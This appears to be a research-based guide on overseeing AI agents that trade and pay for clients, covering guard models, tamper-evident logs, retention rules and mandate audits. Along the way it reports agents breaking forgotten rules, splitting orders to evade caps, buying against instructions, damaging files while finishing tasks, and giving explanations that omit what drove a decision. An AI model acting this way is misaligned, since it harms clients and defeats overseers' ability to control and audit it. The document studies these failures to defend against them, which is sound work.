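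On Qwen3.5-4B, the small model with a GHOST rate of 27.8%, restoring the rule alone reduced the rate to 3.7%, and the check alone reduced it to 1.7%. Using both gave a rate of 1.9%, no better than the check alone, but raised safe completions from 77% to 81%. Vaguer remedies had little effect. A general reminder to follow earlier requirements left the rate at 23.3%, and a summary written specially for the resumed task left it at 27.4%.

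If the language model overlooks a rule or fails to match it to the new request, the program has nothing to check. A firm can avoid this weakness because it knows the client's limits before the agent starts and can write the checks itself.

The tests also covered only rules that require one action before another, such as a backup before a deletion. STAR-Guard can also handle outright bans, but "keep at least $60,000" is neither kind of rule. It requires the gateway to work out a running total before every order.

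### Which limits must sit outside the model

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 simulations with five models to study what agents do once a rule is gone. The tasks were legitimate, in settings from calendars to procurement, and the agent always had a permitted way to finish. In one comparison, agents whose summaries kept the rules never broke them, while agents whose summaries omitted the rules broke them in 87% of runs. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the study shows how much damage a lost rule can do, but not how often summaries lose one.

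There were no violations when the forbidden action was unavailable. This is true by definition, since the researchers counted only actions that took effect, but it is also the reason to enforce a limit outside the model. If the gateway rejects any purchase that cuts into the reserve, an agent that has lost the rule can submit the order but cannot complete the purchase.

A limit should therefore be kept outside the model if it has to last longer than one conversation, if it depends on a running total, or if a single breach could cost the client more than they can afford. The $60,000 reserve and the extra reserve for tax meet all three conditions. The list of permitted recipients should also be kept outside the model.

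The model itself has to follow any preferences that software cannot enforce. The software should reinsert these preferences into its context from the mandate at the start of each run and after each compaction, rather than rely on the agent's own summary. If the broker will not enforce the $60,000 reserve, keeping that money in a separate account protects it even if the agent never sees the rule again.

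### Forecasting what a step will lead to

An action can also cause harm without breaking any written rule. Suppose the client complains about too many messages, and the agent plans to switch off all emails from her broker. This looks harmless on its own, but requests for her approval also arrive by email. The next time the agent needs her permission to sell something, she won't see the request, and it will expire.

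A guard model, which judges an agent's planned action before the agent carries it out, might catch this if it can connect the new step with the earlier arrangement. Most guard models judge only what has already happened or the planned action itself. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name for training a guard model to forecast how the task will continue and use that forecast in its judgment. The resulting guard is called VANGUARD.

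To get training data, the researchers had language models invent tasks and play the agent, while another model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. They cut each record off at important decisions. GPT-5.5 then labelled each partial record as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened next. This produced 75,180 examples, of which 34,100 were safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

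During training, the guard read a partial record and wrote eight forecasts. For each forecast it then made eight judgments. A judgment earned a reward mainly for matching GPT-5.5's label. The reward for a forecast was:

forecast reward = ½ × similarity to what happened next + ½ × average reward of the judgments based on it

The second half encourages forecasts that are both accurate and useful for judging safety. When the researchers rewarded only similarity or only usefulness, failures rose and the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

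Before each action an agent takes, VANGUARD reads the user's instruction and the record so far, writes a short forecast, and judges whether the task is heading for harm. If it answers "unsafe", the agent has to stop.

The researchers tested VANGUARD on four benchmarks with an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The failure rates below are the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe.

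| Benchmark | No guard | Best comparison | VANGUARD | Trained without forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (malicious instructions hidden in data) | 0.166 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe use of tools) | 0.293 | 0.102 | 0.068 | Not reported |
| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 0.288 | 0.123 | 0.088 | 0.143 |
| LPS-Bench (planning long computer tasks) | 0.842 | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.211 |

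The mean failure rate was 0.397 with no guard, 0.230 on average across six comparison defences and 0.071 with VANGUARD. The best alternative is a tougher comparison than the average, with a mean failure rate of 0.160. It was Qwen3-8B, the model from which the researchers trained VANGUARD, so the training more than halved the failure rate.

The largest improvement was on long-horizon planning, where the failure rate fell from 0.842 to 0.075. But a version trained without forecasting achieved more than four-fifths of that reduction, reaching 0.211. Removing forecasting still roughly doubled the mean failure rate, from 0.072 to 0.149, across the three benchmarks where the researchers tested this. Without forecasting, the agent also completed only 53% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, compared with 68% under the full VANGUARD or with no guard. These figures come from one training run and one evaluation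 each, so small differences may be due to chance.

### How far ahead the guard can see

The guard does not forecast the harms that matter most to the client. It is prompted to predict the agent's likely next actions and their "immediate outcomes", and its training examples end when the simulated task ends. An order to buy shares may be finished in seconds, but the resulting tax bill or cash shortage comes months later, after the training example has ended.

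Early warning was difficult even within a task. When VANGUARD could read only the first quarter of each LPS-Bench run, its failure rate was 0.498, worse than the 0.332 of one comparison guard. The rate fell to 0.279 with half the run and 0.151 with three-quarters. That additional evidence may come too late to stop a trade that takes effect early in a task.

The training data is another weakness. The tool results were simulated by models, and a real broker's system may behave in ways the simulations don't cover. GPT-5.5 also supplied the labels, so the guard learned to classify actions as GPT-5.5 did. If GPT-5.5 labeled reinvesting money that a client owes in tax as safe, the guard would have learned to allow it.

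Suppose in November 2026 the client's agent plans to sell some shares at a $1,000 profit and use the proceeds to buy others. A guard like VANGUARD would probably forecast that both orders will go through and classify the plan as safe. But the sale adds $240 to her tax bill, and fifty such sales add $12,000. The gateway's reserve formula accounts for this tax without forecasting anything.

A guard might do better when the Treasury bills mature in June 2027. If it is given the client's instruction and the agent's plan to put all $60,000 into shares, it could flag the risk that she may not have the money in December. But the share price might also rise, so the guard could reasonably rate the plan "potentially unsafe", and in Xiong and colleagues' tests that rating did not stop the agent. A firm that uses such a guard should send these uncertain cases to an approval gate.

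The guard can lose the instruction too. In training, the researchers cut the record of earlier steps to 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, and a year of trading would produce a record many times longer. A firm should give the guard the current mandate with every check, including the $60,000, the date and the tax rate.

It might also ask for a forecast of the client's account at the end of the tax year, on the day her tax is due and on the day she needs her cash. Xiong and colleagues did not test this, so a firm would have to test it before relying on it. An ordinary program should calculate the amounts, including what she would have left if shares fell by 40%. The guard could then focus on consequences that are harder to put into a formula, such as the approval requests she would no longer receive.

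Training a guard on real delayed harm would be slow, because each result could take 18 months to arrive. A better method would be to have qualified people label each planned action by whether it suited the client on the facts available that day. They could label the June 2027 purchase unsuitable immediately, whatever the shares did afterwards.

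## Recording actions so that they can be judged later

A reviewer can judge a trade on the facts available that day only if somebody saved them. The broker's records will show that the account bought 100 shares at $39.90 on 14 September 2026, but not what the client had told the agent, what the agent had read, or whether it had first tried to buy more.

The action log records what the agent did, what information it acted on and under whose authority it acted. Before the agent starts, a firm has to decide what goes into the log.

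### What one entry has to contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, which limits the software checked, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed as a result, what information the agent used, which software versions were running, and who delegated the task to whom. When an agent acts for an investor, the log also needs her circumstances and the state of her account.

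Suppose the invented client's agent is working under the mandate described earlier, with a $5,000 cap on orders and an approval gate once it has spent $7,000 on one company. A complete entry for the September purchase might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 1,482; 14 September 2026, 10:31 to 10:45, New York |
| Instruction | Mandate version 1, in force until 1 December 2026; "buy shares that look oversold", with the client's original message attached |
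| Client facts that day | Aged 61, single; calls herself "aggressive"; needs $60,000 in December 2027; tax rate 24%; confirmed 1 September |
| Account before | $70,000 in cash and Treasury bills; $5,000 paid for Company A and $22,000 for its sector; $18,000 of purchases this month; no orders yet today; $10,000 of net gains realised this year |
| Information read | Share price of $40.00 at 10:30; saved copies of two news articles |
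| Versions | Exact model version, system message, tools and gateway rules |
| Delegation | Client to portfolio agent; portfolio agent to a research agent that could read but not trade |
| First attempt | Buy 150 shares at up to $40.00; gateway blocked it because $6,000 exceeds the order cap |
| Second attempt | Buy 100 shares at up to $40.00; passed every limit; held for approval because spending on Company A could reach $9,000 |
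| Approval | Client approved at 10:44 after seeing the effect on her whole account; copy of the screen attached |
| Tool call | Place order: buy, Company A, 100 shares, limit $40.00, valid today |
| Result | Bought 100 shares at $39.90 for $3,990; broker's order number |
| Account after | $66,010 in cash and Treasury bills, against a required reserve of $62,400; $8,990 paid for Company A |
| Agent's stated reason | "12% below its recent average, with no bad news" |
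| Protection | Hash of entry 1,481, hash of this entry, gateway's signature |

A record of the blocked attempt helps a reviewer interpret what the agent does next. If the agent buys another 50 shares an hour later, a reviewer who can see the original order for 150 will suspect that the agent split the order to get around the cap. Without that record, both purchases look ordinary.

The record has to include a dated copy of the client's details, not a link to her current profile. Suppose she tells the firm in October that she will need $80,000 instead of $60,000. If the software overwrites the old figure, the September purchase will seem to have left her more than $16,000 short, although it was within the limits when the agent made it.

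The log should also cover days when the agent does nothing. In the first section's example, the worst decision was leaving $12,000 of tax money in shares at the end of December, and a log of trades would not record it. At the close of every trading day, the software should therefore record the balances, the reserve and the instructions in force.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe two faults in a system they deployed to check the identities of applicants for consumer credit. Nobody could match the logs of the agents' tool calls to the applicants' cases. The agents also retrieved an out-of-date policy, so they put some customers through checks that the firm no longer required. Internal audit and routine observation, not security testing, exposed these faults. Recording a case number and policy version in every log entry would have made both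 faults much easier to find.

### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five conditions, which they call dimensions of auditability, for an audit that can withstand a challenge.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What a poor log of the September trade might omit |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The number of shares or the price |
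| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The blocked order and the approval |
| Policy checkability | Can we decide whether it complied? | The realised gains that determine the reserve |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The research agent that supplied the news |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | The hashes and the signature |

A log that records only the time of every order covers 100% of actions but is nearly useless for reconstructing them. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately whether an action appears in the log and how many of the fields needed to reconstruct it are kept.

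They also prove that a rule is undecidable if any field needed to check it is missing from every log entry that could have supplied it. An auditor then cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied with the rule or violated it. The proof takes one step, since a decision requires all the needed fields.

Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it affects what a firm should log. To check the client's reserve, an auditor needs her planned withdrawals, her tax rate, her net realised gains, and her cash and Treasury bills after the order. If the log omits the planned withdrawals, the auditor can't check the reserve from the log, even if it records the other three perfectly for 1,260 orders. The auditor might be able to get missing gains from the broker's statements, but the broker may never have known about the planned withdrawals. So a firm should write its rules first,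 list the fields that each rule requires, and build the log from that list.

One of their measures is the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the log. This can mislead because it counts every rule equally. The client's mandate had nine kinds of limit, and a log from which an auditor could decide all but the reserve would score 89%, even though the reserve protects the money she needs most. A firm should name the rules that must always be decidable instead of relying on an overall percentage.

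The framework covers only rules that a program can check, which leaves out suitability. The log can supply the facts, but a qualified person still has to judge whether an action was suitable.

### How hashing and signing protect the log

A firm that is facing a complaint has a motive to alter its log. It can make alterations detectable in four steps:

1. When the gateway finishes an entry, it calculates the entry's hash, a short code derived from the whole content. Changing one digit of the entry produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct another entry with the same one.
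2. The gateway includes that hash in the next entry before hashing the next entry in turn. This links all the entries into a chain.
3. The gateway signs each entry with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.
4. At regular intervals, the gateway sends the latest hash to somebody outside the firm, who keeps it with the date.

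An auditor checks the log by recalculating the hashes. If someone has changed the price in entry 1,482, that entry's hash will no longer match the copy in entry 1,483.

The chain alone catches only careless tampering, because a person who controls the whole log can change one entry and recalculate every hash after it. The signature stops anyone without the private key from doing this, but the firm has the key. A signature also shows only who vouched for an entry and doesn't prove that the entry is true. The outside copy stops the firm from rewriting the log, since a rebuilt chain would end in a different hash from the one the firm sent out. It protects only the entries made before the firm sent that hash.

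The end of the log is the part most vulnerable to undetected tampering. In a short test of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a signed hash chain revealed changes to entries but not the deletion of the most recent ones, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that deals with this by closing the log in batches of 100 events. It combines the hashes in each batch into a single code, called a Merkle root, which lets an auditor verify one event without seeing the other 99. It links each batch to the previous one and publishes the resulting code on a public blockchain.

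They tested the recorder on logs of 10,000 simulated events, tampering at ten positions that included the last two. Ordinary logs revealed none of the tampering. A hash chain caught every reordering, but missed edits and deletions of the final event. With batch codes, the recorder caught all three kinds of tampering at all ten positions. Only the version with the blockchain exposed a forked log, in which the operator shows different histories to different people. There were no false alarms. These results assume that the evidence needed for comparison survives. If an intruder takes over the machine and deletes the latest events, an auditor needs a copy stored elsewhere.

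Structured fields also made the log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the safety check on one destructive command. A text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of which was correct, while a search of the structured log returned only that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

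Recording events takes little time or storage. Each event took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and used 512 bytes. The researchers estimated that publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

For our client's agent, it would be better to close the batch every evening than after every 100 events. If the agent generates 40 events a day, a batch of 100 takes two and a half days to fill, and an intruder could rewrite everything in the unfinished batch. The firm does not need a blockchain for this, because it could email the day's code to the client. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations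 that have not agreed on a neutral third party.

Nian and colleagues report a longer delay, a median of 8.3 milliseconds, for Aegis, a system that some of them developed. It checks each tool call before it runs and then writes a signed, hash-chained record. The delay, measured over 1,000 consecutive calls, includes a network round trip, a scan of the call's content and a check against the rules. The slowest 1% of calls took more than 23 milliseconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the team had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Overheads reported for other prototypes range from 22 microseconds, in *AuditWeave* (2026), to 2.7 milliseconds, in *Proof of Execution* (2026), though the measurements covered different amounts of work. All these delays are negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically needs to respond, so speed is not a good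 reason to go without a proper log.

### Why an intact log may be incomplete

Hashes and signatures protect only what reaches the log. If an order bypasses the gateway, the log will still pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals.

Besides keeping the account's key in the gateway, the firm should compare the log with somebody else's records. Every trade on the broker's statement should match one log entry. *Mandato* (2026) turns this into a planned test in which testers deliberately restart the software or interrupt its services, then measure what share of the calls that reached the outside system also appear in the log. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. The firm could run the same test before launch. It should also have the gateway refuse new purchases whenever the gateway cannot write to the log.

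Blocked orders are harder to verify because the broker never receives them. The gateway can write one entry when a proposal arrives and another when it reaches an outcome, so that an arrival entry with no matching outcome reveals a fault. Nian and colleagues suggest similar markers for the start and end of each phase of a task, but they consider the underlying problem unsolved. Without such markers, an auditor cannot distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

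Reconstructing a lost log is a poor substitute for keeping one. A method from the same research group embeds hidden statistical signals in the text that agents write, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method attributed text correctly only 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Such methods also cannot recover data that was never saved, such as an account balance.

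### What the agent's explanation is worth

In the September entry, the agent wrote that it bought the share because the price was 12% below its recent average and there was no bad news. The entry is reliable evidence of what the model wrote, but weaker evidence of why it bought, because a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what changed its decision.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by adding hints to questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and newer ones may mention hints more often, but an auditor should not assume so without a test.

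Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. Its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary information, and an AI company's contract may forbid customers to store it. A one-line reason from the agent avoids most of these problems and is worth keeping, because an auditor can compare it with the rest of the entry. For example, an agent's claim that it found no bad news is unfounded if the log contains no news search.

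The auditor can get stronger evidence by applying the input-sensitivity test to the real decision, rerunning it with a share price that is not below average. If the agent still buys just as often, the low price was probably not the reason. The firm should rerun a sample of decisions within a few weeks, while the model is still available.

In US consumer lending, a lender that gives a plausible but wrong reason for refusing credit can break the law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. As Guda and colleagues explain, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had warned lenders not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless they were the real ones. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the requirement is in the regulation itself, and amendments in 2026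 left it unchanged.

Tracing a credit decision to the factors behind it is difficult when several agents contribute. If one agent retrieves documents, another summarises them and a third produces a score, the log has to record which document led to which factor. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents, because records of the individual model calls were not enough. A safer design uses agents to collect the facts and a fixed formula to make the decision, so the lender can list the factors exactly.

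### How long to keep the log

The legal minimums vary widely, and some are shorter than the delay before harm appears.

| Rule | Who must keep records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Three years for order records; six for the main ledgers of trades and accounts |
| SEC Rule 204-2 | US investment advisers | Generally five years from the end of the financial year |
| EU markets regulation (MiFIR) | Investment firms | Five years for orders and transactions |
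| Regulation B | US lenders | 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Six months for logs, unless other law provides otherwise |

Keeping the order record for three years would cover the client's $60,000 expense, which falls 15 months after the September purchase. But FINRA's arbitration rules generally allow a customer to bring a claim up to six years after the event, and the broker could lawfully have discarded the record by then. Similarly, an applicant for credit generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the lender may delete the file after 25 months. The broker's rules also don't cover everything in the log. If the client brought her own agent, the broker's records probably don't include the agent's instructions or the news it read.

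The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. But the only financial uses it classes as high-risk are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and setting prices or assessing risk for life and health insurance. An agent that trades shares for a client is not on the list. The EU has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Banks and other regulated institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires, so the six-month minimum for keeping logs will often matter less for them. By itself, that minimum would be too short, because a firm could delete a September log in March, before the client's tax bill is due.

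A reasonable policy for a trading agent is to keep the fields each rule requires for at least six years, and longer if a complaint is open. The client should keep her own copy of anything that affects her tax. If she is still deducting the March 2027 losses on her 2043 return, she may need the trade records until about 2047.

Keeping the log for a long time reduces the client's privacy. The log contains her age, finances and spending plans, and her messages may mention an illness or a divorce. European data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

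Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution, a recorder that puts only hashes and basic details in the chain and stores the full content separately, encrypted with a different key for each event. The firm can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. It can also make old content unreadable by destroying keys, and the chain can still be verified. But it has to destroy the key for the whole batch, because anyone who holds that key can recreate the keys for single events. The firm should therefore keep each client's events in separate batches, so that deleting one client's data doesn't destroy another's evidence. Destroying a key also may not count as deletion under every privacy law.

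The firm can reduce the conflict further by deleting the more sensitive records sooner. Public news articles contain little about the client, so keeping them for years does her no harm. Her conversations with the agent are much more sensitive, so the firm can check that the log contains every instruction the agent relied on and then delete the rest of the conversation early.

### Payments and the missing link to the task

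Payments are the hardest case because no single company has the full record. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

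The agent can do this because websites often give software a standing permission. The customer may have let the agent use her account weeks ago, and that permission is still valid at the checkout. Today's instruction stays with the AI company, so the retailer cannot see it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply part of the missing evidence. It uses signed mandates that are narrower than the mandate for our client's whole account. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. If the customer is present, she approves the final purchase herself. Otherwise, she signs an "open" mandate that sets her limits, and the agent later creates a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase within those limits. The payment processor then returns a signed receipt. In UCP, a related standard for online checkouts, the checkout mandate also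 includes the retailer's signature on the terms, which makes it hard for either side to claim later that the price was different.

According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, Google executives said at the launch that this sequence created a "non-repudiable audit trail", meaning one that the signers cannot later disown. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, and released a version that supports purchases without the customer present.

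Luitel wants a record that links the customer's account, the agent and the task. He also wants task-specific limits, a reference number that every company stores, a check before each action, and records that reveal tampering. He accepts that AP2 meets some of these requirements. AP2 can show the limits a customer approved, but it does not specify how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would generally require agents to record their actions in real time, but it would not expressly require one chain of evidence across companies.

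Google does not appear to have answered Luitel directly. Its best reply is that AP2 would probably have prevented the shirt purchase, since a customer who wanted only a search would not have signed a mandate to buy. But if the retailer also accepts a stored card and an old permission, the agent can still buy the shirt without a mandate.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, raises a problem that AP2 would not solve even if every retailer used it. An agent with a $5,000 holiday budget could keep every payment within the signed limits and still book nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel far from the beach. Wagman wants mandates to include the customer's priorities and the situations in which the agent must ask first, such as before any nonrefundable booking. That would help, but someone still has to translate the customer's request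 into those terms. The log should therefore keep the customer's original words beside the signed version so that a reviewer can find translation errors.

Access to the evidence may matter as much as its quality. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that banks may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, under US rules on electronic transfers, a payment is presumed authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if it went beyond her instructions. Her remaining dispute is then with the company that provided the agent, which holds the record of what she asked for.

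A user is in a much stronger position in a dispute if she has her own copy of the records. The provider should send her a signed record of the instruction and its limits before the agent starts, and a receipt with the same task number when it finishes. A business that deploys someone else's agent can require this in the contract. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies to check, before a dispute begins, whether their agreements give them access to the agent's logs and the record of its instructions.

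## Auditing the record against the rules

An auditor can't check a firm's claim that its agent "always stays within the client's mandate" without knowing which version of the mandate applies, which period the claim covers and which records could prove it wrong. A rule audit starts by specifying these. The auditor then compares the action log with the stated rules and gives each check one of three verdicts: complied, violated or undecidable.

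### Setting the terms first

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists four things to specify before reaching a verdict: the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the question and who writes each one, and the method of deciding. Otherwise, an auditor who has already seen the log could choose, perhaps unintentionally, a period or definition that makes the results look better.

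Suppose the invented client renews her mandate on 1 December 2026. Version 2 lets the agent place orders above $5,000 if she approves them first, and leaves her other limits unchanged. A software update that day accidentally switches off the gateway's blocks, so the gateway records every order and stops none. The auditor doesn't know this yet, and fills in a worksheet adapted from Zhao's:

| Field | Entry |
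|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "The agent always stays within her mandate" |
| Rules and version | Mandate version 2. (1) The client approves any purchase above $5,000 before the agent places the order. (2) The agent spends no more than $35,000 on one sector, which is 25% of the $140,000 it may invest. (3) At least $60,000 stays in cash and Treasury bills. |
| Actions and period | Every share purchase from 1 to 31 December 2026 |
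| Records and writers | Action log (the firm's gateway); approval record (the firm's app); monthly statement (the broker) |
| Method of deciding | One violation disproves the claim for that rule. To confirm it, every purchase on the broker's statement must match a log entry and comply. Anything else is undecidable. |
| Out of reach | Whether the client understood what she approved; whether the purchases suited her |

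To keep the example short, it leaves out the mandate's other limits and the extra reserve for tax.

### Getting a record that the agent does not write

The worksheet includes the broker's statement because even an intact log may omit trades, so the log alone can never confirm the claim. Zhao proves this with two histories that produce identical logs, even though one history includes an unrecorded violation. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain on an agent's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had inserted, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

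The auditor should get the statement directly from the broker and compare the two records in both directions. Checking each trade on the statement against the log reveals trades that the log omits, and checking each log entry against the statement reveals entries for trades that never happened. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, has a similar rule for samples. Its standard *AS 2315* requires an auditor looking for omitted items to draw the sample from a source that includes them.

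Proving a violation takes less evidence than proving compliance, since one clear case is enough. But if the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the auditor first has to establish that the record where it should appear is complete.

### Deciding each case

The agent made four purchases in December. The table shows the agent's total spending on that sector and the safe assets left after each one.

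| Purchase | Approval above $5,000 | Sector cap ($35,000) | Reserve ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December: $4,000, chip maker | Complied (not needed) | Complied ($33,000) | Complied ($78,000) |
| 9 December: $6,000, electricity company | Complied (approved 10:12, ordered 10:15) | Complied ($18,000) | Complied ($72,000) |
| 16 December: $3,500, chip maker | Complied (not needed) | **Violated** ($36,500) | Complied ($68,500) |
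| 21 December: $7,500, drug maker | **Undecidable** (approval has no time) | Complied ($12,000) | Complied ($61,000) |

Ten of the twelve checks ended in "complied", but the firm's claim is false because the agent exceeded the sector cap by $1,500 on 16 December. The amount is small, but the gateway's failure to block the order is more serious, and it leads the auditor to the faulty update. The claim about the reserve holds if the broker's statement shows the same four purchases and no others.

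On 21 December the app recorded that the client approved the purchase, but not the time. She may have tapped the button after the agent placed the order, which would break the rule. An auditor who reported a violation might wrongly blame the firm for a fault in its records, while one who reported compliance would reward it for keeping poor records. The auditor therefore gives the verdict "undecidable" and names the missing field in the report so that the firm can start recording it.

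Under AS 2315, an auditor first supposes that every item with a missing document is wrong. If that wouldn't change the overall conclusion, nothing more is needed. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence and asks why the document is missing. Here the conclusion would change, so the auditor could ask whether the client's phone still has the dated approval request.

Auditors may be unable to judge a large share of cases. The FCA reviewed 377 files of advice to people considering giving up a guaranteed pension, mostly from firms it already suspected of giving poor advice. According to the FCA's *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020), 55% of the advice appeared suitable and 17% unsuitable, while 28% of the files lacked important information. The share of unsuitable advice could therefore have been anywhere from 17% to 45%. Reporting only the 17% would have made these firms look much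 better than the evidence justified.

Zhao has not tested the method, and wrote the records in the paper's worked case as a teaching example. To test it properly, researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete some fields and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable". A firm could run this test on its own logs before relying on the method's verdicts.

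### Auditing the rules themselves

An agent can also pass an audit because a rule has a gap. Suppose it has $80,000 in cash and Treasury bills and buys $4,900 of shares in each of three electricity companies within ten minutes. It has put $14,700 into one sector without asking the client, but each order complies because the approval rule applies to each order separately.

A better rule would require the client's approval for any purchase that brings the previous 24 hours' spending on one sector above $5,000. The second order would then need her approval, since it would bring the total to $9,800. If the count restarted every morning instead, the agent could spend $4,900 just before the market closed and another $4,900 when it opened the next day.

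A longer window catches slower splitting but interrupts the client more often. With a 24-hour window, the agent can spend $5,000 a day without asking and reach the $35,000 sector cap in seven days, compared with seven weeks under a one-week window. The firm can run both versions on last year's log and count the approval requests each would have triggered. The firm does not have to prove that the agent split the order on purpose. The three purchases may have been a sensible way to spread money across the sector, in which case the client can approve them.

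The firm can look for other gaps by testing the rules on past harms to its own clients or somebody else's. For each harm, it rebuilds the log up to that point and runs the rules on it. If no check ends in "violated", the rules don't cover that harm. The table shows this test for four harms that could happen to our client, using only the three rules on the worksheet.

| Known harm | Result under the three rules | Rule that would catch it |
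|---|---|---|
| The agent invests the $12,000 she owes in tax | All complied | The reserve grows with realised gains, and a program checks it daily |
| The agent buys $1,000 of one falling share sixty times | Violated, but only at the 36th purchase | A cap on the money paid for one company |
| The agent sends her account number to an outside data service | No rule applies | The gateway scans outgoing queries for her personal details |
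| The agent switches off the broker's emails, so she misses approval requests | No rule applies | She must approve any change to her notifications |

Her full mandate already covers the first two harms, but not the others. After adding a rule, the firm should run it on ordinary logs to count its false alarms, and keep the bad case as a permanent test. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) suggests rerunning such checks on new test runs whenever the software changes and sending only the changed verdicts to a person.

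Replays can find only harms that somebody already knows about. To find new ones, a firm can test the agent with another model. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play a customer and rewarded it for getting a flight-booking agent to break as many different rules as possible. Scripted tests exposed violations of one of the 20 rules, while the best of the trained testers exposed violations of 11. But over 90% of the booking agent's tool calls were searches, so the testers rarely reached the stage where the agent could make a costly mistake. A firm that copies the method should make sure that its agent gets as far as placing orders in the tests, using simulated money.

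### Why a finished task is weak evidence

An order confirmation is not enough to record a success, because the agent may have caused damage while filling the order. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent does what the user asked but causes damage along the way. They gave coding agents 150 harmless-looking tasks, each with two hidden tests. One checked whether the agent had done the job, and the other checked for a particular kind of damage.

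In one task, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding the same text twice if it was run again. The agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change.

On average, the four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. They caused the damage while completing 58.2% of all tasks and completed only 37.0% without it. About 61% of the tasks that passed the completion test therefore included the damage. Even the safest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed just 44.7% of the tasks safely.

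Chen and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks until weaker agents caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples out of 1,046, so these figures do not measure how often agents cause damage in normal use. People checked 25 of the 150 and considered 21 valid. The tests covered only damage that remained in the files or settings afterwards, and only one kind per task, so they may have missed other damage.

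The study still gives auditors a good reason to check for harm separately. For a share purchase, an auditor would first check whether the agent bought the right shares at an acceptable price. The auditor would then check what else changed, including whether the client still has her reserve, how much tax she now owes, and whether the agent altered any settings or sent her data elsewhere.

### How many actions to check

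A program can easily apply the three rules to every action, so the firm doesn't need to sample. Sampling is useful when a person has to examine each case. At 15 minutes each, 300 cases take 75 hours, and 100,000 would take 25,000 hours.

Suppose an auditor picks 300 actions at random from 100,000 and finds no violations. The highest violation rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level, solves:

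(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

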